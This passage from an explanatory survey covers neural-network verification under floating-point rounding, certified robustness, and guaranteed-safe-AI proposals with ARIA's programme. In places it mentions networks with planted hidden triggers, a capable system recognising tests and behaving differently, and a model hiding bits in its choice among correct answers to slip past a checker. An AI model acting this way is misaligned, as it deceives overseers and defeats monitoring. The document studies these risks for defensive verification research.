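$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-24}$ in binary32. In the example, this gives an error of at most about 2,002, so the result lies between −1,002 and 3,002 whatever the order. The price is an interval twice as wide as the one for the known order.

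Szász and colleagues also tested ten verifier configurations on networks with planted behaviours that appear only under certain deployment conditions, such as a particular precision or order of addition. Every configuration missed at least two of them. The verifiers are therefore not practically sound, but the tests don't measure how often the problem affects networks that nobody has tampered with.

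Two earlier papers reported related failures. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard refuted two verifiers' robustness results using inputs at the very edge of what the verifiers had declared safe. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier failed to detect.

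### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The problem also arose without an adversary in the 2025 verification contest. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine where a verifier had found them, but not when the organisers ran the same inputs on different hardware. The two machines had rounded differently, but neither was necessarily faulty, because IEEE 754 allows both results if the machines add in different orders.

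The organisers had not seen this in earlier contests, and they scored the results twice. The first time, they counted a counterexample only if it violated the property on their own machine. The second time, they allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The top four places were the same both times, but the tools NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
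|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |

Neither rule settles which result is right, because without a tolerance the answer depends on which machine the organisers choose, and with a tolerance an input can count as a counterexample even though the network satisfies the property there by a margin of less than $10^{-6}$. A verifier that correctly returned "holds" can then lose points.

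### How large the effect is in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect with a verifier whose own code is proved correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray had presented that program in 2025 in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. It relies on the margin $m_j(x)$, the winning class's score minus the score of another class $j$. For each $j$ it computes a Lipschitz constant $L_j$, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. It certifies $x$ at radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every $j$,

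$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon.$$

No input within distance $\varepsilon$ can then bring the margin down to zero. Distance here is Euclidean, so the certified region is a ball instead of a box. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it never rounds, but its proof assumes that the network doesn't round either.

$L_j$ usually overstates how fast the margin changes, and one might hope that this slack absorbs the rounding. It doesn't always. Murray took three networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and searched for pairs of inputs that the certificate said must have the same class but that the rounded network classified differently. The search found such pairs for all three, at radii that depend on the number format:

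| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| binary64 | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| binary32 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| binary16 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The radii people want to certify for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger than the binary32 figures. Changing one pixel by one level out of 256 moves an image by about 0.004, so two different images in the usual 8-bit format can't be as close together as the binary32 pairs. In binary16, the radii are in the same range as a one-level change. But that experiment rounded every operation to 16 bits, while tensor cores typically add 16-bit products in a 32-bit format, which should lose less precision.

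Murray then searched at the normal radii, using only real test images and 8-bit changes to them, and found no false certificate for the three ordinary networks. A certificate fails only if the rounding errors exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the slack in $L_j$, and binary32 rounding errors are far too small for that on most images. The search could have missed cases, but the result suggests that proofs in exact arithmetic are reliable in practice for networks like these.

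The verified certifier can't detect whether a network's rounding errors make its certificates false. Murray altered the weights of each network so that its outputs hardly change in exact arithmetic but its rounding errors become much larger, by a factor of about a million for MNIST. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the normal radius. At least 204 were false for Fashion MNIST, and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9 percent of those issued. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a proof that ignores rounding, even if the network does well on tests.

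### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately limits how far the rounded network's output can differ from the exact network's. A larger constant would not account for rounding. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the change in output per unit of distance between inputs has no upper limit.

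The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Let $D_\ell$ be a bound on the distance between the rounded and the exact outputs of layer $\ell$, and let $r_\ell$ be a bound on the size of the exact outputs. Both must hold for every input in the ball. The input itself is exact, so $D_0 = 0$. For a ReLU layer with weights $W_\ell$ and constants $b_\ell$,

$$D_\ell = \big(\|W_\ell\| + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|\big)\,D_{\ell-1} + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\,\|b_\ell\|,$$

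plus a minute term for results close to zero. Here $\|W_\ell\|$ is the spectral norm, the most by which $W_\ell$ can stretch a list of numbers, and $|W_\ell|$ is the same matrix without its minus signs. The first part of the formula is the error from earlier layers, stretched by this one. The rest is new error. With $n$ inputs to the layer, $\kappa$ is roughly $(n+1)u$ as long as that number is small, and the bound holds for any order of addition. Before using the formula, the certifier also has to check that no number in the layer can overflow.

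The last layer turns these bounds into bounds on the margin's error, $E_{\text{centre}}$ at the image $x$ itself and $E_{\text{ball}}$ anywhere in the ball. The new check is

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0,$$

where $\hat m_j(x)$ is the margin that the machine computes. It needs two error terms because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The argument starts from the rounded margin at $x$, moves to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at some other point in the ball, and finally to the rounded margin at that point. If the computed margin is 1 and $L_j\varepsilon$ is 0.7, for example, the image passes when both errors are at most 0.1 but not when both are 0.2.

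These are worst-case bounds, and the actual errors are usually much smaller. Before deployment, engineers can run the network at $x$ in both binary32 and binary64, whose rounding is negligible here, and measure how far the results differ. Murray proves that these measurements can replace part of the worst-case estimate. The table shows the share of test examples that each network classifies correctly and the certifier can certify.

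| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bound | With binary64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

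The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images contain more and larger numbers, which increases the bound on the rounding error, while the radius to certify is smaller. The size of the network isn't the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than a percentage point. The search described above found no false certificate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at this radius, so most of the loss probably occurs because the bound overestimates the rounding error.

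The new certifier rejects every false certificate that the searches found. It certifies nothing for the altered networks, and nothing at all in binary16. For a sum of 3,072 products in binary16, $nu$ is 1.5, and the worst-case error bound is about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values, which is too large to be useful.

The method is fast enough for whole test sets. Computing the spectral norms for CIFAR-10 with exact fractions had taken tens of hours. Murray computes them in binary64 instead, tracks the rounding errors, and proves that the result is never too small. This takes 19.5 seconds, and each image then takes a few milliseconds on a laptop.

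The 2025 certifier's code is verified, but its guarantee covers only exact arithmetic. The 2026 method's guarantee covers the rounded network and was checked in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The guarantee also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest floating-point number and that very small results stay non-zero. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, violates the second assumption in binary32 because it replaces subnormal numbers with zero. Murray ran the experiments on other software and adapted the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour on paper, without a machine-checked proof. The specialised arithmetic of GPUs remains future work.

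### Other verifiers that account for rounding

ERAN, an older tool, adds an allowance for rounding to its bounds at every product, and these allowances accumulate quickly in a deep network. Murray compared the two tools on the five image networks. With its standard binary32 settings, ERAN verified 90 percent of the MNIST images but almost none for the other four networks. Even with a setting that underestimates rounding error, it kept only 1 to 70 percent of its exact-arithmetic results on those four. The comparison somewhat favours Murray's method, because all the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

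*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes FMIPVerify, a tool that builds rounding into a mixed-integer program. It replaces the floating-point network with one that computes intervals of real numbers, wide enough to contain the rounded values. The solver must then rule out a counterexample for every value in those intervals. Yang, Chen and colleagues report better results than with MIPVerify, an established complete verifier. According to Murray, however, they tested FMIPVerify on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

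Mixed-integer solvers also calculate in floating point. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* points out that this can undermine an otherwise sound method and that few verifiers account for their own rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 contest, is claimed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic. But if that only means it rounds its limits outwards, the example with a thousand 1s applies, and the guarantee covers the deployed network only if PyRAT and the network add in the same order.

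A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight general-purpose C verifiers on 912 tasks. C code fixes the order of the operations, so a verifier can model the same rounding that the machine performs, provided the compiler keeps that order.

| Verifier | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong "holds" | Wrong "violated" |
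|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| CBMC with maths library | 75 | 279 | 0 | 25 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| PeSCo with maths library | 19 | 27 | 27 | 18 |

ESBMC made no mistakes in this configuration, but it solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC found more violations but also reported many false ones. Giving it the code of a standard mathematical library, which defines functions such as the exponential, removed most of these false alarms. PeSCo's wrong "holds" results are more serious than false alarms because a user would take them for proofs. The networks in this benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest one that Murray certified.

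### Networks that compute with integers

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store weights and intermediate values as short integers, often of 8 bits, with a scale factor for each layer. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so a library can add the numbers in any order and get the same sum. A product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most $2^{14}$ in size, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products.

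Overflow can make the result of an integer sum depend on the order of operations. Some hardware replaces a result that is too large with the largest number available, which is 127 for signed 8-bit integers. On such hardware, $100 + 100 - 100$ gives $127 - 100 = 27$ from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first. A proof about a quantised network therefore has to show that its sums stay within range.

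After each sum $z$, the network multiplies by a scale $s$ and rounds to an integer $q$. A mixed-integer program can describe this step exactly:

$$q \leq s z + \tfrac12 < q+1, \qquad q \text{ an integer}.$$

The verifier now works with the values the machine actually computes. But the search becomes harder, because an 8-bit output can take up to 256 values, whereas a ReLU has only two cases.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying the exact bits of a quantised network is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a formula over bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP, so this problem is probably harder than verifying a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, which is in NP. The result applies to problems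 that give the length of their numbers in compact notation. If every bit is written out, one can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP.

A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to its quantised version, because quantisation changes the weights and every layer's output. Some methods bound the difference between the two networks, but Murray notes that these methods assume exact arithmetic for both.

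### Fixing the order of operations

Floating-point arithmetic can return different results for the same input, even on the same chip with the same software. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. The library chooses the split based on the size of the whole job, including the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). It might add 4,096 products in one run when the batch is large but in four runs of 1,024 when it is small. On a shared server, one user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system.

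*TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations run by someone else, names two further causes. Libraries merge several operations into one GPU program, which can change where rounding happens, and parallel processors can finish in a different order each time.

Engineers can prevent this by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch size and always combining the parts in the same order. This reduces speed, because no single split suits every batch size. *TAO* mentions libraries of reproducible operations, as well as a training method that uses higher precision and records rounding decisions so that another GPU can repeat the run exactly. It describes the loss of performance and the engineering effort as considerable. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that uses tests to work out the order in which a given system adds. If the order is fixed and FPRev has identified it, a verifier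 could compute intervals in that order, making them valid for the deployed network.

*TAO* itself avoids the overhead by accepting results that differ slightly. It sets a tolerance for each operation from theoretical error bounds and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, it narrows the dispute to a single operation that takes little computation to check. This can show that someone ran the right network to within rounding error, but not that the network has any particular property.

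Reproducible execution doesn't replace an error bound either, because a network can return the same inaccurate result every time. To reproduce the machine's results exactly, a verifier also needs a precise model of each operation, and IEEE 754 doesn't fix the results of exponentials or tensor-core operations. It does fix the result of each addition and multiplication, but the network's output still depends on the order in which the software performs them.

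## What can be guaranteed when nobody can write the specification?

Without a specification, nobody can prove that a network does its task correctly, but weaker guarantees remain possible. Engineers can prove a few properties of the network, estimate its failure rate from tests, surround it with a proved safety mechanism, or accept only outputs that come with a proof. A more ambitious proposal is to define safety in terms of a mathematical model of the world and check an AI system's actions against that model. Supporters and critics disagree about whether anyone can confirm that such a model is accurate, and about how many serious harms it could describe. A British research programme set up to demonstrate the approach has since moved its applied work to cybersecurity, where much of what the model must describe is software.

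### A pedestrian in pixels

Take a network $N$ that decides whether a camera image $x$ shows a pedestrian. A full specification needs a formula $\text{Ped}(x)$ over the pixel values that is true exactly when the image shows one. The claim to prove would be

$$\text{for every image } x,\quad N(x) = \text{“pedestrian”} \iff \text{Ped}(x).$$

A first attempt to specify "person" in an image might require an upright shape with a head, two arms and two legs. This misses someone half hidden by a parked car and accepts a person on a billboard. Each exception needs another clause, and the clauses contain words like "leg" and "billboard" that have no formula over pixels either.

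If somebody finished the formula, a computer could evaluate it on every camera image and its pedestrian detections would be correct by definition, so nobody would need the network. Engineers train a network for this task because they have many labelled examples and no formula.

A specification doesn't always make the implementation redundant. Checking that $w$ is the rounded square root of $b$ is easier than finding $w$, so the specification of a square root is useful even though it doesn't provide a fast circuit. A similar specification for pedestrians could say that $x$ shows a pedestrian if some three-dimensional scene with a person in it would produce $x$. This would require a definition of a person and a model of streets, light and cameras. It would also accept a picture of an empty street, because the scene could include a person hidden behind a wall.

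For a language model, "the answer is not harmful" is even harder to specify, because harm depends on more than the text. A dose of medicine that is right for an adult can be dangerous for a child. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a formal specification would need a very detailed model of the world to predict the effects of a piece of advice. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A proxy, such as a list of banned phrases, may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a system is optimised to satisfy it.

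In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia and colleagues suggested a way around part of the problem, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise as specifying the whole system when a component's task is too hard to formalise. For example, "this image shows a pedestrian" has no definition in pixels, but "the car never hits anyone" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. To prove that statement, engineers have to divide it into requirements on the components, some of which have no specification to start from. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose inferring those requirements automatically. Such an analysis might find that the detector can be allowed to miss a pedestrian at 100 metres but not at 40. The detector then has a precise requirement, but someone still has to establish whether it meets that requirement on real images.

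### Proving only part of the behaviour

Without a full specification, engineers can still prove the properties they can write down, such as local robustness or a limit on an output. The proof covers only those properties, so the rest of the system's behaviour has to be tolerable or controlled in some other way. Some provable properties are worth very little. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that a language model's probabilities for the next token lie between 0 and 1.

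A partial proof can still be valuable, as with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the software would not fail because of bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would lower the chance of failure from about 50 to 40 percent.

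Partial properties can also catch errors that a fuller specification misses. Intel's check for data leaks, for example, worked without specifying what the undefined outputs should be. The compact proofs about small transformers gave a stronger guarantee by bounding the models' accuracy over every input, but only because the right answer, the largest of four numbers, was already known.

### Estimating the failure rate from tests

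If the tests are a random sample of the situations that matter, a statistical guarantee can replace the proof. People still have to judge each result, but they can recognise a pedestrian in a photograph without a formula that defines one.

Suppose a system fails each independent test with probability $p$. The probability that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ tests without a failure, one can therefore state with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

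$$p \;\leq\; 1-\alpha^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence the bound is about $3/n$, so 3,000 correct results in a row support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or on anything inside it. (Randomised smoothing uses similar sampling to certify local robustness, with random noise around one input as the distribution.)

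Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The test supports that bound with only 63 percent confidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the test supports a bound of three failures per million miles.

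Showing that failures occur at most once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials. Combining components can help. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But fog that blinds a camera may also weaken a laser sensor, in which case the two error rates can't simply be multiplied.

The guarantee also lapses when the situations change. Suppose that after deployment a share $w$ of the inputs comes from situations that the tests never sampled. The tests say nothing about those inputs, so the best bound on the overall failure rate is

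$$(1-w)\,p + w.$$

If $w$ is 1 percent, the bound stays above 1 percent no matter how many tests the system has passed. Deployment itself can cause the change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would invalidate the million-mile figure.

Attackers create a worse kind of change, because they look for inputs that fail. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. Running more tests doesn't help with that unless they look the same as real use.

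### Putting a proved mechanism around the network

A third approach leaves the network unverified and proves properties of a simple monitor and a backup controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. The monitor lets the network act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

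A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the proof works. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $d$ the distance to the obstacle, $T$ the time between decisions, $a$ the greatest possible acceleration and $b$ the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. At each decision, the monitor checks that

$$vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} \;\leq\; d.$$

The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next decision, and the third is the braking distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. If the inequality holds, the network may issue any command until the next decision. If it doesn't, the backup applies the brakes. At 20 metres per second, with $T = 0.1$ seconds, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ metres per second squared, the left-hand side is 42.8 metres.

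The invariant is that the car can still stop in time, i.e. $v^2/2b \leq d$. If the check succeeds, the invariant will hold at the next decision whatever the network does. If it fails, braking preserves the invariant. The proof is a few lines long and doesn't involve the network's weights.

The monitor relies on physical assumptions about braking and distance. On ice, the braking deceleration $b$ might be 1 m/s² instead of 5, and stopping from 20 m/s would then take 200 metres instead of 40. The measured distance also has to be right. A radar can measure the distance to an object without classifying it, so the monitor needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it will also brake for an empty cardboard box.

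The best-known success of this kind involved conventional software. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme, cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can contain unverified software, but it doesn't show that a monitor can contain a neural network whose mistakes look like plausible steering commands.

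The backup has to suit the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would itself be dangerous. A chatbot has an easy backup because it can refuse to answer. But its monitor would have to recognise harmful answers, and it has nothing to replace the missing specification as physics does for the car's monitor.

### Checking every output

For some tasks, a model can supply a formal proof with each program or mathematical argument it produces, and a small trusted program checks the proof, as in the hardware projects where language models write proofs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, stress that this check works however capable the model becomes, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable.

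Models have become much better at finding such proofs. On miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written as formal statements, success rates rose from 26 to 63 percent within a year, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9 percent in April 2025. These rates measure how often a model proves a statement that people have already written correctly, so they are weak evidence of how well models can do other parts of the work, such as writing the statement.

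The approach suits tasks where a specification already exists. For example, when a model translates a program from C into Rust, the old program defines what the new one must compute, as a reference model does for a chip. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues counted only simple cases of this task as solved. Proof checking can also improve training. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to satisfy only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

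When no formal specification exists, someone has to write one, and a checker can't verify that it matches what its author intended. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. Language models make weaker versions of this mistake. In the study by Wu and colleagues, most of the hardware properties written by language models were true but missed most of the planted bugs.

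Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train models to translate informal mathematics into formal statements. Under this method, a translation counts as correct if a prover can prove it and if it helps to prove other results as the original did. The second condition matters because the first alone would reward translations that are too easy to prove. Meeting both conditions is evidence that a translation is correct, but does not prove it.

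A correct output can still carry a hidden message. If a task has $2^k$ correct answers, a model can hide $k$ bits in its choice among them, for example in the layout of a program. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring, in addition to the proof that the answer is correct, a proof that it is the only correct one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have a single correct answer, so the essay also suggests a weaker measure, which is to limit how much information the choice can contain.

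### Specifying safety over a model of the world

The most ambitious response tries to replace the missing specification. Dalrymple and colleagues call it guaranteed safe AI and build it from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model. For a proposed action $a$, a typical requirement would be

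$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}, \quad \Pr\nolimits_M(\text{harm} \mid a) \leq \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of models that might be true and $\delta$ is the risk that society has agreed to accept.

This moves the specification from pixels or words to their consequences, and people can more easily say which consequences they want to avoid. The AI system can stay a black box because the verifier only has to check the actions the system proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking those actions to be easier than explaining the system. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

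A proof that needs only an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, is still valid if the model gives that limit without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. The model can cover human behavior in the same way, by listing everything people might do and requiring the action to be safe in every case.

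A guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is actually safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 99 percent for ten steps but only 37 percent for a thousand, which is one reason to verify short periods and then renew the approval.

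Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. They add that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can plan reliably in the real world, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But this last argument shows at most that the AI system would have such a model, perhaps in a form nobody can read, and the researchers doubt in the same paper that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable.

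Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only route to AI that is guaranteed to stay under control, and they want to build the requirement into hardware. Chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect AI to write the programs and proofs, while people keep control of the specifications with AI's help.

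They recommend starting with specifications that are easy to write, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a system can meet such a specification and still be insecure, as one of their own examples shows. They report that the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been correct throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

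### What the critics dispute

Doubts about the idea predate the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any design with such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computation. Dickson makes a more detailed case, using DNA synthesis as his main example. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas the human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

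*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that this is the wrong calculation, because ruling out infection only requires checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Each check covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious rule. The essay concedes that even these checks are beyond current capabilities.

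The reply greatly reduces the computation but also narrows what "harmful" means. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a proof about viral entry doesn't cover that. A longer list of forbidden routes would cover only the routes somebody had thought of.

Another dispute is about what the proposal promises. Dickson takes its supporters to claim failure rates of 0 percent. Martinez Suñe objects that the 2024 paper allows probabilistic specifications and asks only for a bound on the risk. That is a fair correction, but a bound calculated from a model is still only as reliable as the model. Hatfield-Dodds makes this point when he says the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it. He would rather researchers spend the time working out directly which threats matter and why a system would or wouldn't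 cause them.

He also argues that any conclusion about a network is irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. Murray's experiments suggest this goes too far for ordinary networks in binary32. In any case, guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on proofs about the weights of large models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that such proofs are out of reach.

The central disagreement is over whether anyone can validate a world model. Supporters rely on overapproximation and on monitors that switch to a backup when observations don't match the model. In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible.

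In traffic, a model in which any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment is sound, but under it a car could never pass a pavement at normal speed. Someone on the pavement can be in front of the car within a second, and a car at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. To allow normal driving, we have to assume that pedestrians stay where they are, which is usually true, but only data can show how often it fails. The guarantee is then partly statistical again and can lapse in the same way when behaviour changes.

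Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu was a small exercise of this kind, with a world model in which the other aircraft flies straight. Such a simplified model can show that a system is dangerous more easily than it can show that it is safe. The collisions the study found are convincing because real aircraft sometimes fly straight, but its proof of safety for one range of speeds is less convincing because it doesn't cover cases where the other aircraft turns.

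The second disagreement is about whether a world model could express the harms that matter, and how many of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and accepts that it suits chatbots poorly. But the essay also presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. One commenter asks how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The essay proposes keeping people away from the system and releasing only verified answers. This could work for a grid controller, but it gives no guarantee for systems that people talk to directly. Dickson's example, misinformation, belongs with these systems and can include even a genuine photograph presented out of context.

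Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to narrow, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to general-purpose AI to argue that they are urgent. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to provide one through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to have advanced AI control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

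ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview that he now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for applications to physical systems, but the first-round projects continue. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It makes cybersecurity the first application area and describes early international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before.

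The results ARIA describes are still preparatory. Its *Safeguarded AI* page features a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains that interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and began working with industrial partners. The work has not yet produced a deployed AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA opened another round of applications in September 2026 and plans to notify applicants on 30 November.

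ARIA attributed the change of course to the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so it doesn't show that the critics were right about world models. The theoretical part of the programme still aims to model physical and uncertain systems. But the change postpones the test that Hatfield-Dodds asked for. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple named as a possible first demonstration, would deal only with data packets and programs, where even critics like Dickson accept that proofs work.

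Ammann also acknowledges in her plan that better tools won't remove the need for specifications. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. She suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Verification would then show that a model doesn't contradict itself, but the model could still be wrong about the world.
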